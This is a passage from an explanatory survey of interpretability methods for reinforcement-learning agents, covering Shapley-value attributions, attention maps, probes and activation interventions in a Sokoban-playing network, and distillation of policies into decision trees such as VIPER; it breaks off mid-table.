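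Suppose each turn costs the vehicle 1 point, arriving earns 10, and there is no discounting. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 either way. At the second, a left turn yields 9 and a right turn takes the vehicle off the map, for −1. A random turn there is worth 4 on average. Under SVERL's rule, the direction and the distance each get the following scores:

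| | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The first sign influences the turn but not the return. It also lowers the prediction, because it identifies the junction where the value is 8, and the average over both junctions is 8.5. At the second junction, the sign prevents a mistake that would reduce the return. If Agent A is driving, the arrow gets all the credit there, with outcome scores of 5 for direction and 0 for distance.

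Negative scores are easy to misread, because a feature can have one even when removing it would not help the agent. Another example in the 2025 paper is a small grid where the agent should go east from square 1 and north from all the others. In square 2, its expected return is 6.83 if it knows neither coordinate, 7 if it knows only the column, 6.5 if it knows only the row, and 7 if it knows both. The row by itself is misleading, because square 1 is in the same row. The row's score is ½ [(6.5 − 6.83) + (7 − 7)], or about −0.17, but the agent would do equally well without the row coordinate, since the column alone already gives 7.

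The researchers made this kind of mistake themselves. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) explained why the y coordinate of an agent driving a taxi around a grid mattered more than its x coordinate. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. They say that their discussion was not entirely wrong but looked at only some of the combinations of features. Their explanation had seemed plausible even though the numbers were wrong, which can easily happen with saliency maps too.

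Every score is also measured against a baseline, which is what the agent does on average. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, report that one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout their recordings, so its scores were negligible for every feature. The baseline also complicates summaries of a whole policy. For industrial compressed-air systems, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) aggregates scores over many inputs to find the features that matter consistently. But Beechey and colleagues prove that, under their rule, a plain average of the scores over the states an agent visits is zero for every feature, for both behaviour and predictions. Qian and colleagues instead plot the average absolute score, which stops positive and negative scores from cancelling but loses the direction of the effect.

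### Why a value network does not explain performance

Most earlier applications used SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee released in 2017 to estimate Shapley values for any model. Researchers ran it on either the policy or the value network of agents that handle power grid emergencies or control traffic lights. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that a value network's Shapley values do not identify which features help the agent do well, even though the network estimates how well the agent will do. They gave one example where the scores should be zero but are not, and another where the scores are zero but should not be.

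The first example is a grid of four squares where the best move is always north. The Q-value of going north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones, so the average is 8.5. In a lower square, learning the row changes the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north whatever it sees, so hiding the row could not affect its return.

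The second is noughts and crosses against an opponent that never makes a mistake. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the value of every position is 0 and every square gets a score of 0. This holds even in a position where the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. When Beechey and colleagues computed outcome scores for the same position, the opponent's two marks scored highest, as expected.

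Both errors occur because the value network estimates the expected return of the agent's original policy, which has access to every feature. Hiding a feature from the network changes the estimate but not the policy. The problem is even clearer in an actor-critic agent, because the critic doesn't choose the actions.

Scores for a value network can still explain the estimate itself, such as why a critic rates one patient's prospects lower than another's. For a DQN, it is more useful to subtract the scores for one action's Q-value from those for another's. By the linearity axiom, the differences are each feature's contribution to the gap between the two Q-values, which determines the agent's choice between those actions. They still don't measure how much the agent's results depend on a feature.

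The confusion persisted in 2026, when Qian and colleagues described the SVERL papers as work on value-function outputs. Those papers warn against reading Shapley values of value-function outputs as an account of performance.

Running SHAP on a policy can also give misleading results if the software treats the action's code number as the output, because SHAP then averages the codes. If 1 means left, 2 means brake and 3 means right, an agent that turns left half the time and right half the time appears to brake. SVERL avoids this by explaining the probability of one action at a time.

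### Conditional or marginal removal

SVERL uses the conditional rule, one of two common averaging rules, which fills in missing features only with values that occur alongside the known ones. The marginal rule, which SHAP usually follows, fills them in from any recorded state, as if they were unrelated to the known features. The two rules agree when features are independent, which they seldom are in real states.

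The road signs show the weakness of each rule. The conditional rule gave the distance half the credit for a turn that depended only on the arrow. The marginal rule gives the correct scores for that vehicle, 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, but it does so by combining the arrow from one sign with the distance from the other. It therefore runs the policy on a sign that points right and reads 2 miles, which doesn't exist on the route. This is harmless if the network doesn't use the distance, but otherwise the scores depend on the network's output for a state that never occurred in training. Atrey and colleagues raised the same objection to blurred screens.

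Researchers disagree about which weakness is worse. Beechey and colleagues use the conditional rule mainly because they consider outputs for impossible states uninterpretable. They add that most networks use every feature to some degree, so few features should score exactly zero anyway. That argument is weak, because the conditional rule can give a large score to a feature that should score near zero because the network barely uses it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective" and recommends the marginal one. But the marginal rule is causal only in a limited sense. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that it corresponds to changing the numbers that enter the model, not the real quantities they describe.

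In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained an agent with eight input features to move a lever to a target angle with a robot arm. When the arm was pushing the lever, the marginal method gave more credit to the distances between the gripper and the lever, while a third method, causal SHAP, gave more to the angles of the arm's joints. Both sets of features contain much of the same information about the arm's position.

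Causal SHAP needs a person to specify which features affect which others. Remman and colleagues placed the joint angles before the distances, and they attribute the extra credit to this ordering. The software also forced them to include a link they did not believe in, from the joint angles to the opening of the gripper. They argue that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. But some of that intuition went into the ordering, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the scores describe the network.

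### Correlated vital signs

Vital signs are correlated in much the same way. Take an invented agent that recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, whenever the mean arterial pressure is below 65. It makes no use of the systolic pressure, the peak of each heartbeat. Suppose both pressures are low in 45 per cent of the recorded states and normal in another 45 per cent. In 5 per cent only the mean is low, and in the remaining 5 per cent only the systolic is. The agent recommends the drug in half of all states, and with certainty for a patient whose pressures are both low. The scores for that patient are:

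| Rule | Mean pressure | Systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the conditional rule, a low systolic reading by itself raises the probability of the drug from 0.5 to 0.9, because nine out of ten such patients also have a low mean pressure. The systolic reading therefore receives two fifths of the credit. A doctor who saw these scores and suspected a faulty systolic reading might distrust the recommendation, although correcting the reading would not change the recommendation.

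The marginal rule explains this agent correctly but could fail for an agent that uses both systolic and mean pressure. It might combine this patient's systolic pressure of 80 with a mean pressure of 95 from someone else's record. Systolic pressure is the peak, so the mean can't be higher, and the network would be giving a dose for a patient who could not exist.

Clinical models do have inputs of this kind. *ISeeU* (2019) applied Shapley values to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and takes systolic and diastolic pressure as separate features. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a simpler score, which measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values across observations while leaving the other features fixed. This can also produce impossible patients if two features are closely linked.

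If a doctor wants to know which numbers the recommendation depended on, the question is about faithfulness, and the marginal score is the better answer as long as the filled-in states are realistic. The conditional score measures which readings would let someone guess what the agent will do. One partial remedy is to score related features as a group, as Beechey and colleagues suggested in 2023 for agents with thousands of features. In the invented case, blood pressure as a single item gets 0.5 under either rule, but that score no longer shows which of the two readings the agent used.

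### The cost, and learning to approximate

With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each needs an average over the agent's states. Sixteen features give 65,536 subsets, and 36 give about 69 billion. *BXRL* (2026) puts the limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. The usual shortcut is to sample. Saulières describes two versions in SHAP that save time by considering only some of the subsets: Kernel SHAP for any model and DeepSHAP for neural networks. Sampling has to be repeated for each new state, and again whenever the policy changes.

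Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to produce the scores instead. Their method, FastSVERL, works as follows for behaviour:

1. Take a state that the agent has visited and hide a random set of its features behind a value that never occurs. Train a first network to predict the agent's action probabilities from what remains. Many states look the same once features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is v(C) under the conditional rule.
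2. Train a second network to output one score per feature for a given state and action. For random subsets C, training pushes the scores of the features in C to add up to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the value with every feature hidden.
3. Share out any remaining error equally among the features, so that the total is exact.

After training, one pass through the second network gives all the scores for a state. Beechey and Şimşek prove that these scores would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training reached the lowest possible error. Explaining outcomes requires a further network, which estimates the return of an agent that sees only part of one state. There is no such proof for that network.

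They tested the method mostly on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and receives clues after each guess. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, so they could compare the approximations with exact values. For outcome explanations, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01 over 20 runs, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1 on returns that range from −2 to 1. Errors in the first network carried over into the later ones.

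They then trained the behaviour networks on much larger versions:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The amount of training hardly changed while the number of states grew more than six-thousandfold. But these figures count updates until the training error stopped falling, and nobody can compute exact scores for games this large to check the results against. The second network may have learned to reproduce the first's mistakes. Beechey and Şimşek checked one position and found that the scores credit the recent guesses that determine the answer and give no credit to the empty rows. This is encouraging, but it again relies on judging that the explanation looks sensible. They did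 not test whether the scores help people understand an agent better, and they call for such studies.

A variant drops the first network. Whenever training needs v(C), it picks one stored state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. Each pick is noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the smallest Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training time for behaviour scores and was as accurate as training on exact values of v. It saved little time for outcomes, where most of the computation goes into estimating returns.

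The variant needs matching stored states, which are easy to find with letters and clues, but two patients rarely share the same pulse, temperature and blood pressure. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that stored experience covers continuous states only sparsely, and suggest training a model to fill the gaps.

SVERL is also difficult to apply to an agent trained on hospital records, because it averages over the states that the agent itself would visit, while the records contain the states that patients reached under their doctors' decisions. Beechey and Şimşek studied a milder version of this problem, in which the data came from earlier stages of the agent's own training. They weighted each stored decision by its probability under the final policy divided by its probability under the policy that made it. This reduced the error, though not to the level of fresh data. A program can store the probability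 it gave to each of its past decisions, but researchers would have to estimate the probabilities for doctors' decisions.

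## Inside the network: attention, probes and interventions

Saliency maps and Shapley values relate a network's inputs to its outputs without showing the computation in between. Researchers have studied that computation in two ways. Some build the agent with a layer whose numbers a person can interpret. Others take an ordinary trained network, search its activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input) for something meaningful, and change them to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

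### Agents with an attention layer

An attention layer takes a weighted average over the parts of an input, and it computes new weights for each input. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, put one in the middle of an Atari agent, so that information about the current screen can reach the policy only through that layer. It works like this:

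1. Image-processing layers, which also keep a memory of earlier frames, turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location gets a key of 8 numbers and a "value" of 120 numbers (which has nothing to do with the value of a state). Both also get 64 fixed numbers that encode the location's position.
2. The policy network, which has a memory of its own, produces four queries from that memory. A query has 72 numbers, as many as a key with its position code.
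3. At each location (i, j), the program multiplies the query q and the key K number by number and adds up the products. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to 1: A_ij = exp(q · K_ij) / Σ exp(q · K).
4. The answer to the query is the weighted average of the values, Σ A_ij V_ij. The policy network receives the four answers and selects an action.

For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 at three locations would give weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Researchers can display each query's weights as a heat map without further computation.

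In most games, the high attention weights lay on the player's figure, the enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, they ran along the corridors ahead of the player, and Mott and colleagues interpret this as the agent scanning possible routes. In Space Invaders, two spots of high weight, which they call trip wires, moved with the player's ship, one on each side. The ship dodged when a bullet crossed one of them.

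They also tested whether the agent acts on what the maps highlight. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they pasted a fish into the picture at a time and place where none appeared in training. The weights shifted to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The pasted fish could not die, so the agent turned back and fired again. In a second test, on four games, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. Scores held up, so the locations with low weights contributed little.

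Pixels at locations with low attention weights may still have contributed substantially. The image layers mix information from neighbouring locations before the attention layer receives it, and their memory can carry information one location further with every frame. A high weight on an empty corridor might therefore bring in information about a ghost that was recently beside it.

### What the layer does to the score

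On a scale where a human player's score is 100 per cent, the attention agent's median over 57 games was 407 per cent, against 285 per cent for an agent without memory or attention. Results varied enormously between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 547 per cent and the other agent 9 per cent, while in Chopper Command the attention agent scored 12 per cent and the other 5,885 per cent. The comparison agent also had a different and deeper image network, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of attention.

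Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, ran a cleaner comparison. They added an attention layer, which they call FLS, to a standard PPO agent and left the rest of the network alone. This "sparse" version produces coarse maps. A "dense" version has different image layers, in which each weight covers a smaller patch of the screen, so its maps are sharper. They trained five agents of each kind per game. The average scores were:

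| Game | No attention | Sparse (coarse maps) | Dense (sharp maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Any drop in score from the coarse maps was too small to distinguish from the large variation between plays of the same game. The sharp maps lowered scores considerably in four of the six games. Nikulin and colleagues attribute part of the loss to a step in the dense version that sums the features over the whole screen and so discards their positions. When they added the same step to the sparse version, its score fell in every game. Mott and colleagues attach position codes to the keys and values to avoid losing this information.

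Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with recordings of where human players looked. A few entries in their table are below chance, including those for the dense version in Space Invaders, although they write that all the models did better than random. They also interpret single frames. In Breakout, the sharp maps highlighted the end of a tunnel as soon as it was complete, which they take as a sign that the agent treats shooting through it as a good strategy. Atrey and colleagues had objected to this kind of reading of saliency maps, and their objection applies equally to maps that come from inside the network.

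### Do attention weights explain an output?

In 2019, researchers in natural language processing debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. For example, suppose a classifier judges a film review by a weighted average of its words' values, where "brilliant" and "moving" each have a value of 3 and the other words have 0. Weights of 0.8 on "brilliant" and 0.1 on "moving" give 2.7. Swapping the two weights still gives 2.7, but "moving" now appears to be the main reason for the prediction.

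Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed what the second one proved. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights directly, separately for each text, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so an alternative set of weights was likely to exist.

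Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They scored classifiers by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls as missed cases or false alarms increase.

- Give every word the same weight. For sorting news articles by topic, F1 hardly moved (0.960 against 0.964), so the learned weights were unnecessary and could not explain much. For detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
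- Train the same network again from other random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a good deal between runs, so finding alternative weights for these patients is less impressive.
- Hand the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, F1 was 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to be different.
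- Train a whole network to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked. On film reviews, one such network kept an F1 of 0.906, although its weights differed from the original ones by 0.41 on average, on a scale that ends at 0.69.

The last result supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, since it shows that two networks can make the same predictions with different attention weights. But the alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the third test suggests they were also less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's status as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Later, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested how well attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it cannot serve as an explanation, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*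 (2024) reports a view that the answer depends heavily on the language task.

Some of this carries over to agents, most directly the equal-weights test. Mott and colleagues ran something close to it by training agents with fixed queries that did not depend on the policy's memory. Over seven games, the median score fell from 541 to 275 per cent, so adapting the query to the situation helped. The exception was Seaquest, the game with the pasted fish, where the agents with fixed queries did much better.

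The argument about alternative attention weights applies only partly to this agent. Each query has 540 attention weights and its answer has 184 numbers, so many other sets of weights would give exactly the same answer. But the agent can produce only the sets of weights that a 72-number query can generate, which excludes nearly all of those alternatives. This is the same objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter raised. Repeating their last test would require training a second agent that plays equally well with different attention weights.

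Like a blur map, an attention map does not show what the policy network stores from earlier frames. That stored information bypasses the attention layer, as do the previous action and reward.

### What a probe can establish

Attention maps are available only for agents built to produce them, but a probe works on any network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's activations, while the network stays unchanged. A linear probe has one list of weights, w_k, for each possible answer k. Given the activations g, it computes a score w_k · g for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest score. Researchers prefer linear probes because they are too simple to do much computation of their own, so if one succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

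A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, which are nearly always equal, and the output layer multiplies a by 4 and b by 0. A probe could read the concept from b, even though b has no effect on any action. Or it might split its weight equally between a and b, much as the conditional Shapley rule split the credit between two blood pressures.

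Intervention can show that the network uses a and not b, because the action changes when a researcher changes a but not when she changes b. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe learned has a weaker effect than it should, because half of the change goes into b, which the network doesn't use. An intervention can also produce activations that never occur in normal play, just as blurring can produce screens that never occur, so a strange response is hard to interpret. A response that fits the prediction is better evidence, because random disruption would seldom produce it.

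### Looking for plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a kind of agent called a DRC, which plays Sokoban very well. It has no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. Yet it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before its first move, as one would expect if it plans.

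In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model-free agent really plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts under their influence. Their agent has three layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. They call each run a tick. The board is 8 by 8, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, so they could look for a concept square by square.

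Bush and colleagues first probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. For both concepts, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. To get the labels, they let the agent finish the puzzle and recorded what it did. Since "never" is correct for most squares, they scored the probes by F1 averaged over the five answers, so that a probe that always answered "never" would score badly.

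The probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, although each had only 160 weights and read the 32 numbers for a single square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the information about a square is stored at that square. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a parallel study of the same design, probed all three layers together on hard puzzles. It reports an F1 of 86 per cent for box direction and 72 per cent for agent direction. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

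Bush and colleagues then tracked how the probes' predictions changed from tick to tick. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they show, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Sometimes a longer route replaces a short one that turns out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, the probes' F1, averaged over 1,000 puzzles, rose during the 15 extra ticks, so the represented plan was getting closer to what the agent later did. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests on examples in which a person can see why the first route was bad.

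The last step was intervention. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long way to do the same thing, where the agent normally takes the short one. To write a prediction into a square, they added the probe's own weights to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

They wrote "never" on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long way. There were 200 puzzles of each type (25 designs, rotated and reflected), and as a control they used random vectors of similar size. The success rates were:

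| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The figures for the agent's route are weaker evidence than they seem. The random vectors' results varied so much (a standard deviation of 38 points in layer 3) that at least one of the five must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the puzzles. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route sends the agent the other way. The result for boxes in layer 3 is more convincing, with 80.6 per cent success against 4.1 for the random vectors. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the probes also showed a plan along the whole long route after the interventions, though the interventions had written only the first arrow.

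Further evidence comes from the first 50 million steps of training, during which the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point as the probes began to work well.

### Information that the agent hardly uses

The 2024 study tested interventions on ordinary hard puzzles instead of specially designed ones. It changed the activations by the smallest amount needed to raise the probe's score to a chosen level, and measured how often the agent's next action changed to match. The "best case" column counts a trial as a success if the intervention could produce any of the alternative moves.

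| Probe predicts | F1 | Effect, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box is next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Changing the "next box" reading rarely changed the action, so the intervention gives little support to the idea that the agent decides which box to move next and then moves it, though the F1 column alone might suggest this. The intervention does not refute the idea either. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they edited only one square at a time, and the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. Edits also tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into a hopeless position, which is why the best-case figures are so much higher.

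The probes also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it does this to gain time for computation. At the start of such a circle, the box probe's F1 was 51 per cent, against 68 at comparable moments elsewhere, and it then improved faster than usual. They tested the idea by making the agent stand still for six steps first, which removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of pauses, the agent went on to follow the same path for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent of puzzles. A saliency map of the board would have helped little here, because nothing on the board made the agent walk in a circle.

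The two teams disagreed about whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. Bush and colleagues thought its behaviour resembled a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value, did not find one, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this sense.

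### How the network extends a plan

A year later, some of the same researchers had changed their minds. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the DRC's channels one by one. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so there are 96 channels in total. They found 59 that directly represent future movement, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Path channels can be read without a probe.

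To check the labels, the researchers erased the stored contents of the path channels at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 41.3 per cent when they erased only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and by 10.5 per cent when they erased the 37 non-path channels. So the path channels hold most of the long-range plan, but not all of it.

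Since they knew where the plan was, they could read from the network's weights how it grows:

1. The first layers mark a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Small tables of weights, called kernels, copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. Some extend routes forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets.
3. Other kernels turn a corner, by passing a mark from the "down" channels to the "right" channels, for example. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.
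4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels spread these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for another route to form.
5. Where two routes leave the same square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the last step on a puzzle with two equally good routes. When they removed the network's connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different starting points. The original network had trained only on small boards, but after they multiplied its extension kernels by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 puzzle.

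This also revises the 2024 conclusion about search. Two complete routes can be active at once, and their strengths work somewhat like values. The earlier probe did not find this, so a probe's failure to find something is weak evidence that it is absent.

The comparison with probes confirms the worry about correlated activations. Editing the box channels directly redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, against 82.5 for the 2024 box probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had put some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. (The highest score, 99.7 per cent, went to the channels that pass the next action to the output, which is hardly surprising.)

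The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect the box to the target first, after fewer ticks. The path channels contain no record of a route's length or of the 0.1-point penalty for each step. An observer would naturally say that the agent takes a short route to save points, and would not have guessed the faithful explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The step penalty explains why training produced this mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't compute the penalty, so in an unusual puzzle the agent can choose a route that loses more points than another.

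### A goal in a maze and concepts in chess

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent whose goal was in doubt, unlike that of an agent in Sokoban. It had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Predictions based on distances in the maze were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

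Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network respond to the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most probable move at the point of decision changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but also something else.

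They could also redirect the agent by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value at the desired spot. The agent then often walked there and ignored the real cheese. However, it was hard to send far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Subtracting the activity that the cheese produces made the agent less likely to go for it, but adding more had no effect, which would be unexpected if these channels simply controlled how strongly the cheese attracted the agent.

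In each of these cases, researchers thought of a concept first and then looked for it in the network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts this way, even though AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. But this method cannot find concepts that no human has thought of.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations without naming them in advance, and kept the ones that seemed both new and teachable. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrate the concepts, and all four improved at solving them. The sample is small, and the result concerns teaching more than explanation, because a concept can make someone a better player without being what led AlphaZero to a particular move. Still, the study shows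 that a network's activations may contain useful knowledge that experts lack, which an explanation limited to familiar concepts would leave out.

### Beyond small games

The Sokoban work is the most complete account of a trained agent's decisions described so far, but it was done under unusually good conditions. The network has about 1.3 million weights and keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look. Sokoban's rules are exact, and the researchers could replay any puzzle as often as they liked. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

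Robotics researchers have started to use probes on much larger networks. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) monitors robots while they work by applying linear probes to policies that receive camera images, joint readings and an instruction in words, and that output several actions at once. A probe used for monitoring doesn't have to read information that the policy uses. If the information correlates with failure, the probe can still trigger an alarm in time, at least until the robot meets conditions in which the correlation no longer holds. Researchers would still have to intervene in the network to explain why the robot did something.

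An agent that recommends treatments would also be harder to study than the Sokoban agent because researchers couldn't get labels for the probes in the same way. The Sokoban labels came from letting the agent finish the puzzle, but it would be unsafe to let an untested agent treat a patient. Hospital records show only what the doctors did next, not what the agent would have done. Researchers could still probe the network for facts in the record, such as whether a patient's kidneys are failing, and change the activations to see whether the recommended dose changes. That would test only one decision at a time. To look for a plan over several days of treatment, they would need a simulated patient, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

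## Surrogate policies: replacing the network with a readable model

A surrogate policy is a simpler model that imitates the network, so people can read it instead. It is usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares a feature of the state with a threshold, and each leaf at the end of a branch holds an action. The agent at the edge of the ice would need a tree with only two tests and three leaves. If there is no ice ahead, the agent goes straight on. If there is ice, it goes round when the detour takes four steps or fewer, and otherwise crosses.

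Such a tree can explain the network, or replace it and choose the actions itself. Researchers train the tree in much the same way for both uses, but it must meet different standards in each.

### Why copying recorded actions fails

The obvious method is to let the network play, record each state with the action it chose, and train the tree to predict the actions. But one mistake can take the tree into a state that the records do not cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Levine and colleagues describe the same problem in offline learning.

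*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed the effect in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A simple controller learned to steer from images recorded while a person drove. Recording more laps did not reduce how often the controller fell off, because the person's laps were nearly identical and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, and the recordings contained no examples of getting out.

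Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples in the states the imitator reaches. In the first round, the expert plays and a program trains an imitator on the recordings. In each later round, the current imitator plays, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state reached, and the program trains a new imitator on all the examples so far. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

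A network is a convenient expert because a program can query it about any state with very little computation. However, the actions it chooses may be poor in states that its training did not cover. DAgger has still worked well in practice. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate networks, and DAgger did better than plain copying on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

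### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake would cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, point out that a network trained on reward also provides Q-values, which show how much a wrong action would cost. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses this information as follows:

1. Let the network play several games, and record each state with the network's action.
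2. Give each recorded state s the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). This is the return that the network expects from its own choice, minus the return from the worst possible action.
3. Draw a new training set from the records, picking states with probability proportional to their weights.
4. Train a decision tree on this set with a standard algorithm (CART), which adds one test at a time.
5. Let the tree play several games, label every state it reaches with the network's action, and add these to the records.
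6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then test all the trees and keep the best.

Take an invented driving agent that can accelerate or brake, and whose records contain only two states:

| State | Times recorded | Network's action | V(s) | Lowest Q | Weight | Share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90 | Accelerate | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 8% |
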